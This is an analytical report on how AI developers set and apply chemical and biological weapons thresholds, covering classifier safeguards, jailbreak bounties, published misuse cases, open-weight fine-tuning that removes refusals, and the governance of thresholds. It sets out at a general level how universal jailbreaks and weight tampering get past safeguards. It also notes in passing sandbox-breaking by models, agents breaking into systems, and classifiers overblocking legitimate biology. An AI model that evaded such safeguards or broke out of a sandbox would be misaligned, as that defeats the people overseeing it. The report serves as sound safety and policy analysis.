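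The contrary evidence concerned originality and judgement. Mythos 5 was good at combining and extending published work, but reviewers rarely considered its ideas new, and it tended to propose needlessly complicated designs. It carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. Its timelines were too optimistic, and it did not account for how small errors add up over a long project. In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, developed catastrophic scenarios with its help. All five chose the same class of agent, and scrutiny found critical gaps in every plan.

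The chemists found similar weaknesses. The model made arithmetic errors, gave different estimates when they repeated a question, and stated invented quantities as confidently as real ones. The attacks it helped to plan were plausible in theory but had physical and scaling problems that it could not solve.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for caution about the impressive results. AI models tend to do less well in real work than on well-defined tests, which Anthropic knows best from software engineering. It also found that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes a lot of expertise, both in the science and in using language models. The second reason matters less for CB-2 than for CB-1, because the attacker in CB-2 is a well-resourced team that could presumably hire someone who is good at using language models. Anthropic expects better prompting and software to reduce some of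 the faults its reviewers found.

Anthropic also lists among the limitations that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. This gap in the evidence means the designs might fail or might work better than the reviewers expected.

#### Measured cut-offs and expert opinion

Anthropic had set reference scores in advance for the two computer-based tests. The model beat the only one for the virus test, as had every model since Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the genetic-sequence test, its average score beat the lower reference score, the 75th percentile of human participants, but not the higher one, the best participant's score. Anthropic regards success on either test as necessary but not sufficient for the abilities that concern it, so no score on these tests alone would have placed the model over the threshold.

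Anthropic therefore placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 almost entirely on the basis of expert opinion. The reviewers used standard rating scales, but Anthropic names no rating at which it would have concluded that the model could replace a specialist, and it set no measured cut-off for weak ideas or poor strategic judgement. Staff with the relevant expertise weighed the evidence and wrote up their analysis, colleagues commented on it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The complaints about originality and over-optimism came up in several separate exercises, which makes them more credible than any one reviewer's impression. But another group of experts could have read the same results and concluded that the model had reached CB-2.

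Anthropic also handled uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. It treated the model as having crossed CB-1 because it lacked compelling evidence to the contrary. It was also unsure about CB-2, but concluded that the model had not crossed it. Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, which required a model to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, a model close to CB-2 would have been treated as having crossed it. A gentic.news article argues that the difficulty of measuring these abilities biases judgements towards "not crossed", and suggests adding intermediate warning levels.

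There is some case for requiring more evidence at the higher threshold. Safeguards for CB-2 have to restrict advanced biology, which is useful to many legitimate researchers, so needless safeguards do more harm than at CB-1. But wrongly omitting safeguards also risks a greater loss, since the threshold concerns weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. In the earlier calculation, both *C* and *L* rise, and Anthropic has not argued that *C* rises faster.

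The label mattered less in practice than it might have, because Anthropic added protections anyway. It gave the public version, Fable 5, new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and planned to offer the full capabilities to vetted users. Anthropic still thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unguarded model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not believe that such states were making this a priority. It judged the overall risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any earlier model, with significant uncertainty.

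Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September. MCNAIR's published independent review found that the decision rested mostly on the model's failures in exercises run by people, where it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas and could not reliably assess its own accuracy. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since May. If a later model overcomes those weaknesses, Anthropic will probably have to rely on similar small expert panels to detect it, and these take time to organise and don't always agree.

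## What safeguards does a crossing trigger, and what misuse have developers seen?

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put several layers of protection around the model, expecting each to miss some attempts at misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different methods to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research by its users. The ASL-3 safeguards were mainly designed to stop novices, but these users were working scientists, several with links to state programmes.

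### The layers under ASL-3

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections against CBRN misuse. The first layer, which Anthropic's models already had, is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Newer models aren't always better at refusing. In its September 2026 tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than the older Opus 5.

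The main addition was a set of real-time classifiers, separate language models that read the user's messages and the main model's answers and block information needed for the weapons Anthropic is most worried about. Even if a user gets the main model to cooperate, the classifiers can still block the question or the answer. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company wanted them to target only the most dangerous misuse.

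More powerful classifiers review the traffic afterwards. Because users aren't waiting for the result, these classifiers can use more computing power and may catch what the real-time ones missed. They can't take back an answer, but they can alert staff that someone has got past the other layers. TIME reported that Anthropic removes users who persistently try to get past them.

Anthropic also pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Its bug bounty programme offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how good the answers were and how many questions it worked on. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to find a good one, the top payment equals $520 an hour. The programme depends on finders earning more by reporting a jailbreak than by selling it, so Anthropic hires firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

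Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can generate variations on it and retrain the classifiers to recognise them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, Anthropic retrained a classifier on the first half, and the success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and checking the result took one or two hours, though deploying a new classifier could take days.

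Some customers have a legitimate need for answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic checks by hand whether such an organisation is genuine, follows its policies and keeps its systems secure. If so, Anthropic can give the organisation a model without the real-time classifiers.

The layers are stronger together than separately. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers, the classifiers block 90% of attempts, and the attacker can keep trying. The attacker will need about 400 attempts, and about 360 will fail. If each failure has a 1% chance of alerting a reviewer to the account, the attacker has only about a 3% chance of finishing unnoticed. A universal jailbreak would remove this protection, because the attacker could get all 40 answers without any failures. This is why Anthropic's bounties and monitoring concentrate on universal jailbreaks rather than isolated bad answers.

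### What the published figures measure

Before release, Anthropic ran the new classifiers on several sets of biological material and counted how often they blocked the question or the answer.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP questions | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Material from a trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Harmful questions altered with known jailbreak techniques | 99.7% |
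| Effective attacks from an earlier bounty programme | 98.3% |

The first two figures are low because those question sets leave out the most hazardous material, so Anthropic didn't expect or want to block everything in them. The 72.3% figure looks high for narrowly targeted safeguards, since a classifier that blocks most of the virology questions would probably also block many that virologists ask in their ordinary work.

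Anthropic produced all 10,000 test examples from just 25 questions, using techniques it already knew. The 99.7% result is impressive as a measure of how well the classifiers resist those techniques, but a determined attacker would look for a new one.

Tests with people give a better idea of that danger. In an earlier study of the same kind of classifier, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Testers spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 with a similar result, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Skilled testers have still found some ways past such safeguards, usually with a lot of effort and some loss of quality in the answers.

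Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed in 2025 were smaller than those tested in the large red-teaming exercises, and that it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. They might therefore have been easier to get past.

Both choices reduce the computing bill and possible delays from real-time classifiers, which run on every exchange. Sharma and colleagues, who developed the design, reported in 2025 that a practical version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

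That average is small, but the burden falls mostly on people who work in biology. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist new attacks, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding more examples of harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably fix this.

### When are the safeguards good enough?

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic thought it impossible to quantify this standard reliably. Instead, it decided that it had to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make and use a CBRN weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way of each. It acknowledged that the policy could be read more strictly, as also requiring safeguards against unlikely routes.

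Anthropic worried most about misuse through a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. Such jailbreaks were easy to find for most models without classifiers. With the new safeguards, Anthropic expected an effective one to be publicly available on no more than about one day in five to ten.

How reassuring this is depends on how an attacker would use the model. Anthropic assumed that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. If the novice needed help on 30 separate days, and could get it only when a public jailbreak was available, getting that help would take 150 to 300 days. A novice who could get every answer in one sitting would typically wait only about a week for a jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that a novice might obtain a plan quickly and carry it out alone, and that its safeguards offer less assurance against this.

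Anthropic also considered whether an attacker might find a jailbreak privately, buy one, abuse a trusted customer's access, or steal the model's weights. It judged each route unlikely, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning because the company keeps the details of its threat models secret. It committed to repeating the assessment at least once a year.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a Safeguards Report before the company releases a High model. The report has to show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework suggests arguing that malicious users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

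Red teaming supports the first argument, a measured detection rate and a quick response support the second, and careful vetting supports the third. OpenAI can combine the arguments, for example by blocking most users and vetting the rest. Like Anthropic, it has no numerical pass mark, so its leaders judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Google's safety case for a model at its Critical Capability Level must also account for how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. Google tests the safeguards, improves them and revises the case until its governance body accepts it. Considering the likelihood of misuse allows, in principle, weaker safeguards for a model that few attackers would want to use. It also gives Google more room for judgement, because Google has to estimate attackers' behaviour as well as the strength of its own defences.

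All three companies therefore decide for themselves whether their safeguards suffice, based on a written argument. xAI sets a numerical limit on answers to restricted queries, but a system could stay well below it in ordinary tests and still fail completely against one user who had found a universal jailbreak.

### What the blocks cost biologists

The safeguards became much broader in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that a sophisticated attacker could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A narrow classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to develop, so Anthropic chose to release the model for other purposes and accept that the block would frustrate biologists.

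When a classifier blocks a question to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the question to a weaker Claude model. Help Net Security reported that at launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that covers biology, cybersecurity and other subjects. The model could still have been useless to biologists, because if they accounted for 2% of sessions and the system blocked every one, they would add only 2 percentage points to the total.

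Users quickly objected to the blocks, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that they also covered questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The writer accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological danger without publishing good evidence, and feared that governments would respond with rules that held back new treatments.

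The complaint about overblocking was justified, and Anthropic had expected it. In August the company retrained the classifier with more detailed descriptions of harmless uses, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Most health and educational questions then got through, but Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards just as robust. The classifiers still block most biology research tasks.

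The complaint about evidence is harder to settle, because Anthropic's judgement of the model rests largely on small expert exercises. But if Anthropic had waited for better evidence, it would have had to withhold the model or release it with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professional researchers access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. For organisations that don't want Anthropic to keep their data, it is also developing a system that would monitor prompts and answers stored on the customer's own computers.

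Vetting lets Anthropic judge the person asking as well as the question, which helps when a vaccine developer and an attacker would ask the same thing. It probably suits large companies and universities best, since independent researchers and new companies may find it harder to prove they are legitimate. It also makes approved accounts valuable to attackers, who may try to steal them, so Anthropic examines applicants' security.

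### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. In all five, the users had bypassed rules that bar access from certain countries. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published such evidence from its own platform.

| Subject of the research | Claude model named | What Claude did | Did the classifiers block it? |
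|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | None | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant request |
| Bird flu | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Helped with data analysis, ideas and study design | Kept the user on weaker models |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Opus 5 | Drafted a complete grant application | No |
| Animal venoms | None | Helped build a database and software for designing new molecules | Mostly not |
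| Toxins | None | Helped redesign toxins and write progress reports | Mostly not |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the virus in ways that might help vaccine developers but could also make it more dangerous. In the application, civilian researchers appeared to be in charge, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform used by dozens of life scientists. It banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then sent sensitive questions to other companies' models.

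The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic thinks the models the researcher used gave limited, mostly clerical help, and that its stronger models would have given much more. It considers the case a success for its classifiers, which kept the researcher from using the stronger models for the work. That seems fair, but the case also shows the risk of leaving a model such as Haiku 4.5 under weaker safeguards. The protection lasts only while the company's least protected models are too weak to help much with such work.

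Opus 5 gave more substantial help in the smallpox-related case, drafting the whole grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifiers allowed this because the research explicitly aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic did not estimate how much the model improved or sped up the scientists' work. The scientists may have been able to write the application without it, and a grant application is only an early step toward a finished experiment.

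The researchers in the last two cases presented their work mainly as a search for medicines. Both had state support, and one told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. The classifiers mostly let them continue because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not specialists from studying new molecules. Anthropic eventually banned both users for breaking its rules on location. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have stopped them if they had been in a permitted country.

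#### How much do the cases show?

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It withheld their names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Secrecy about a project's purpose is weak evidence of malice, since researchers may also hide their work to protect a discovery or to use a product unavailable in their country. But researchers who mean no harm may still be working for a weapons programme. Anthropic points to the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

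Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described these as involving potentially concerning activity, but Anthropic itself describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable potential for misuse, without saying how many. The total is therefore better evidence of how widely such institutions use Claude than of how many weapons projects there are.

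Anthropic chose the five cases as illustrations, so they are not a representative sample either. Anthropic can also describe only what it detected, and investigators who concentrate on foreign state institutions will find more scientists than lone novices. The absence of novices from the published cases could mean that the safeguards deter or stop them, that few have tried, or that Anthropic has missed them.

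Anthropic reports no attack connected with any of the cases and does not present them as evidence that one is imminent. The cases provide little evidence about the novices covered by CB-1. They are more relevant to the well-resourced teams covered by CB-2 and to state programmes, for which Anthropic no longer has a threshold. They show that capable scientists at state-linked institutions want these models enough to break the rules to get them.

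Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone can't prevent misuse of its most advanced biological capabilities, because the same request may come from someone developing a drug or a weapon. It wants to combine classifiers with vetting and with records that investigators can examine later. The cases support this conclusion fairly well, since the military link in the chikungunya case and the instruction to keep the toxin reports vague only became suspicious in context. But vetting will be hardest for these users, because they had real scientific credentials and would probably have passed a check that they were genuine researchers.

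## Do one developer's thresholds help if other models are as capable?

An attacker can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protection. If Anthropic blocks a dangerous request and the attacker gets the answer from an equally capable model, Anthropic hasn't prevented the misuse. One developer's safeguards make a difference only if some attackers don't switch models, or if its model can do things that less protected models can't.

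Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 99 of them. If a third of those 99 then get the same help from an unprotected model, the safeguards have prevented 66 cases of misuse. The number falls to about 10 if nine in ten do.

Nobody has measured how many people switch models, but some do. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case sent sensitive questions to other companies' models. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices. A group that already uses five systems loses little when one refuses. The bird flu researcher, however, kept using Anthropic's models, sending thousands of messages to the weaker ones after its classifiers had blocked the stronger ones.

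### What the frameworks allow

Marginal risk is the additional risk a release creates, given what people can already do with other available models and tools. OpenAI and Google use fixed baselines to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a competitor's release can't change that decision, though it can change what the company has to do in response.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released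 a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but OpenAI would still need some safeguards to release one. OpenAI may drop the clause in the rewrite of the framework that it announced in August 2026.

Those conditions apply only when OpenAI formally lowers its requirements. But its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models in every decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's poorly protected model could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate without any public announcement.

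Google has a similar provision with fewer conditions. When it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider whether another public model has reached the same capability level with less effective protection, since releasing Google's model would then be less likely to add much risk. Its allowances for weaker security and for beneficial open releases give it more discretion. Google's governance body still has to approve a release, but the company doesn't have to disclose how much the comparison influenced the decision.

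Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections for known weapons whatever its competitors do. It must publish a comparison of their models and safeguards with its own if it finds a high level of industry-wide risk from AI systems like its own and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to competitors. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

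Anthropic has made other commitments that depend on competitors, but the strongest ones don't cover chemical or biological weapons directly. Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model if it had a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures that Anthropic had not yet matched. It defines "highly capable" by the automation of AI research, so a model that reached only CB-1 or CB-2 would not qualify. A weaker commitment covers all models: if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay a release.

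| Developer | What a competitor's model can affect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards required at High or Critical | No meaningful increase in overall risk; public announcement; safeguards still stronger than the competitor's |
| Google | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and how much security is adequate | Internal approval |
| Anthropic | Whether to go ahead when risk across the industry is high | Published analysis; approval by the board and the Trust if the comparison plays a major role |

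### How protection could fall

Suppose three companies offer equally capable models. Safeguards at companies A and B stop 99% of misuse and those at company C stop 90%, so every attacker uses C. A wants to save money and block fewer legitimate biologists, so it relaxes its safeguards until they stop 92%. This adds no risk, because attackers still prefer C. B does the same for the same reasons.

C then improves its safeguards to block 99% of misuse. Attackers move to A or B, where 8% of misuse gets through. If A and B had kept their safeguards at 99%, only 1% would now get through. Neither can fix this alone, because if A returns to 99%, the attackers will use B.

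OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this. If OpenAI has to stay more protective than C for as long as it uses the clause, it must tighten its safeguards when C does. But the condition helps less if C weakens its safeguards, because OpenAI could then lower its own a little further each time C does. Google has no equivalent rule, though it may revise its assessment after a release.

Many real attackers, unlike those in the example, would not know which model had the weakest safeguards. Every reduction in safeguards would then add some risk, and a company that assumed otherwise would underestimate the effect of its decision.

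### Is restraint by one company worth anything?

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic gave this reason when it replaced its earlier policy. That policy had committed it to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

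The argument is reasonable if the competitors' models are as capable and as poorly protected as the company believes. But a company that wants to release a model has a motive to believe this, and the facts are hard to check. Anthropic took sixteen months to move from a precautionary designation to a positive finding about its own models. OpenAI would find a competitor's closed model even harder to judge, because it could normally test the model only with the refusals and classifiers in place.

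OpenAI could test an open-weight model much more thoroughly than a closed one, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI's clause is therefore easiest to use when the competitor's model is open. But the requirement to be more protective than the competitor is then easy to meet, since the competitor can't enforce any safeguards. The only real constraint left is OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

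A leading developer will sometimes accept a delay for safety while its competitors continue. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, though its concerns were mainly about controlling the models, not CBRN weapons.

### Why open weights are different

An open-weight release lets anyone download model weights that they would otherwise have to steal, and run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the developer can't recall the model afterwards.

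Users can also undo the model's training to refuse. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of versions without guardrails are already available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so an attacker may not need the skill to remove the guardrails. Guerra says researchers have done some work on safeguards that resist tampering, but it is unclear whether they will ever succeed.

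Open weights also have benefits. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because closed models had misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. Biologists have a similar reason to use open-weight models when Anthropic blocks their legitimate questions.

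### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, for biology, they wanted to learn whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High threshold and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do.

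In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it to answer biology questions, find errors in laboratory protocols and use a web browser more effectively.

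The researchers compared the altered model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests, and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. Despite the extra training, it did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

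On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, on which gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models even before the harmful training. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the harmfully trained model did not reach the High threshold, and the company released gpt-oss.

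This was a much better test than checking how often the released model refused, which would have shown little about what an attacker could do with it. The comparison with other open models was also cautious in one respect, because the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High is less reassuring. The month before, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it was only slightly more capable than o3. So the altered gpt-oss was close to a model that OpenAI thought too risky to release without extensive safeguards. If its judgement proved wrong, OpenAI could still add safeguards to ChatGPT agent or withdraw it, but it could do neither with copies of gpt-oss. One would expect a company to want a wider safety margin for an open release.

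The test also can't account for better training methods or tools that appear later, which an attacker could apply to the same weights. Comparing each open model with the existing ones permits the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes. If each release scored 3 points above the best so far, five releases would raise the frontier by 15 points. An absolute limit such as the High threshold can stop this if the developer sets and applies one.

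#### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in place, so anyone who undoes that training can use it. If the model never learned the material, an attacker would have to supply it.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They trained both models not to refuse and expected o4-mini to do better on biology. The two performed about equally well, so the reduction had no substantial effect on the scores.

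Halving the biology data had a disappointing result, but this is weak evidence against filtering in general. A model may learn a fact just as well from half as many examples, but removing every example could make a real difference. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the filter for hazardous material. Most of OpenAI's tests cover harmless biology, so they could miss a gap in the model's knowledge of weapons.

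Wallace and colleagues concluded that an attacker might not gain much by simply training gpt-oss on more of the data, since halving it had reduced the model's biology ability very little. But the altered model could also search the web, and OpenAI had found earlier that browsing substantially improves scores on biological risk tests. A model can look up public information that its developer removed from the training data, so filtering is likely to work best for knowledge that is hard to find online.

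### Where open models stand in 2026

Guerra's team found the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" in capability to frontier models. She gave no scores, and no government institute seems to have published biology results for the leading open models of 2026.

Reflection AI published the most detailed scores, though it makes open models itself and so isn't a disinterested evaluator. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which is within the range of the leading closed models' scores on the full test. The questions and settings differed, but there is no sign of a large gap in troubleshooting virology experiments.

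Estimates of general ability show a larger lag. Transformer put the lag at about 15% of performance. CBS News reported in October that Moonshot ranked its best open model, Kimi K3, behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it claimed better results in some categories. A percentage gap is hard to convert into months, and neither comparison concerns biology.

Open models may trail by more in the abilities that matter for novel weapons. Two of Anthropic's models had similar benchmark scores but performed very differently on a day-long protein-design project, and nobody seems to have published results for open models on similar work. The situation is more worrying for known weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI treat their own models as having reached CB-1 or High partly because they can't rule it out, and scores like GLM-5.2's would make it hard to rule out for the best open models too.

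Few developers of open models have published the evidence needed to settle the question. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open models and reviewed 37 open model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open weights and have thresholds that cover CBRN weapons. METR listed the French developer Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which makes GLM-5.2, among the developers without a published framework. No Chinese developer of a leading open model appears to have published a CBRN threshold of its own. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed no CBRN tests of their 2025 models. They may test privately, but outsiders can't take those tests into account.

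### Can thresholds buy enough time?

Even if open models eventually catch up, safeguards on the first models to gain a dangerous ability can delay its spread. Others could use the delay to build defences that don't depend on AI developers. Guerra's team at RAND proposes four kinds: limiting access to dangerous information, stopping attackers from getting materials, detecting misuse early, and deterring attacks by responding quickly and tracing them reliably. DNA synthesis screening is an example of the second kind. Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences, so an attacker with good instructions might still fail to get the material.

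The benefit of the delay depends on how long the defences take. Suppose they will be ready in two years, and until then a freely available model with a certain ability would add 3 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophic attack. If everyone had the ability today, the added risk over the two years would be about 6 points. Safeguards on closed models would avoid about 3 of those points if open models lag by a year, but only 1 if they lag by four months.

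People who think there is still time can point to Guerra's statement, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The Stanford biologist Drew Endy likewise thinks chatbots' present effect on biosecurity is relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. As Guerra stresses, an attacker also has to produce and release a weapon, so a capable open model doesn't make an attack easy.

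Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, told the Irish Times that within a year he expected a breakthrough in AI and biology as alarming as the one in hacking, and potentially a serious incident. The forum essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that guardrails built into a model offer little or no defence once the model is open.

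The defences are also incomplete. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives still called for stricter controls on synthetic DNA, in an open letter mentioned in the Greek summary. Screening may become less reliable as models improve. Claude Opus 5 partially succeeded in Anthropic's computer-based screening test, which suggests that rules written for today's models could soon need replacing.

For known weapons, the leading companies' thresholds have probably already provided most of the delay they can, because open models now do about as well as theirs on the available tests. The thresholds still make misuse less convenient and give investigators a chance to notice it. They are easier to justify for novel weapons, where the best closed models may still have a real lead and the potential harm is greater. Even then, the delay reduces the risk only if governments and DNA suppliers make use of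 the extra time, and no AI developer's framework can require them to.

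## Who can change the thresholds, and who checks the developer's judgement?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write their own thresholds, judge their own models against them, and can reword them. Anthropic and OpenAI have reworded theirs, and Anthropic once changed a threshold two weeks before announcing that a new model fell just below it. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to publish a framework but let them set the capability level themselves. Outsiders see some of the evidence behind these decisions, usually because the company has invited them.

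### Anthropic's changes before 2026

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, had a single threshold in this area, for models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make CBRN weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic added a second, for models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. Its examples were designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, and dramatically lowering technical barriers.

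When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it also admitted to several lapses under the first version. It had finished its latest tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it then relaxed the deadline it had missed, extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

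### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a roadmap of public goals, recommendations for the whole industry, and plans that Anthropic thinks it can carry out alone.

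Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the reasons. The company had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade competitors and governments to act too. It had also hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could provide alone. But the evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong case, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The highest safeguards also looked unachievable, and Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5, RAND's top security level, is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

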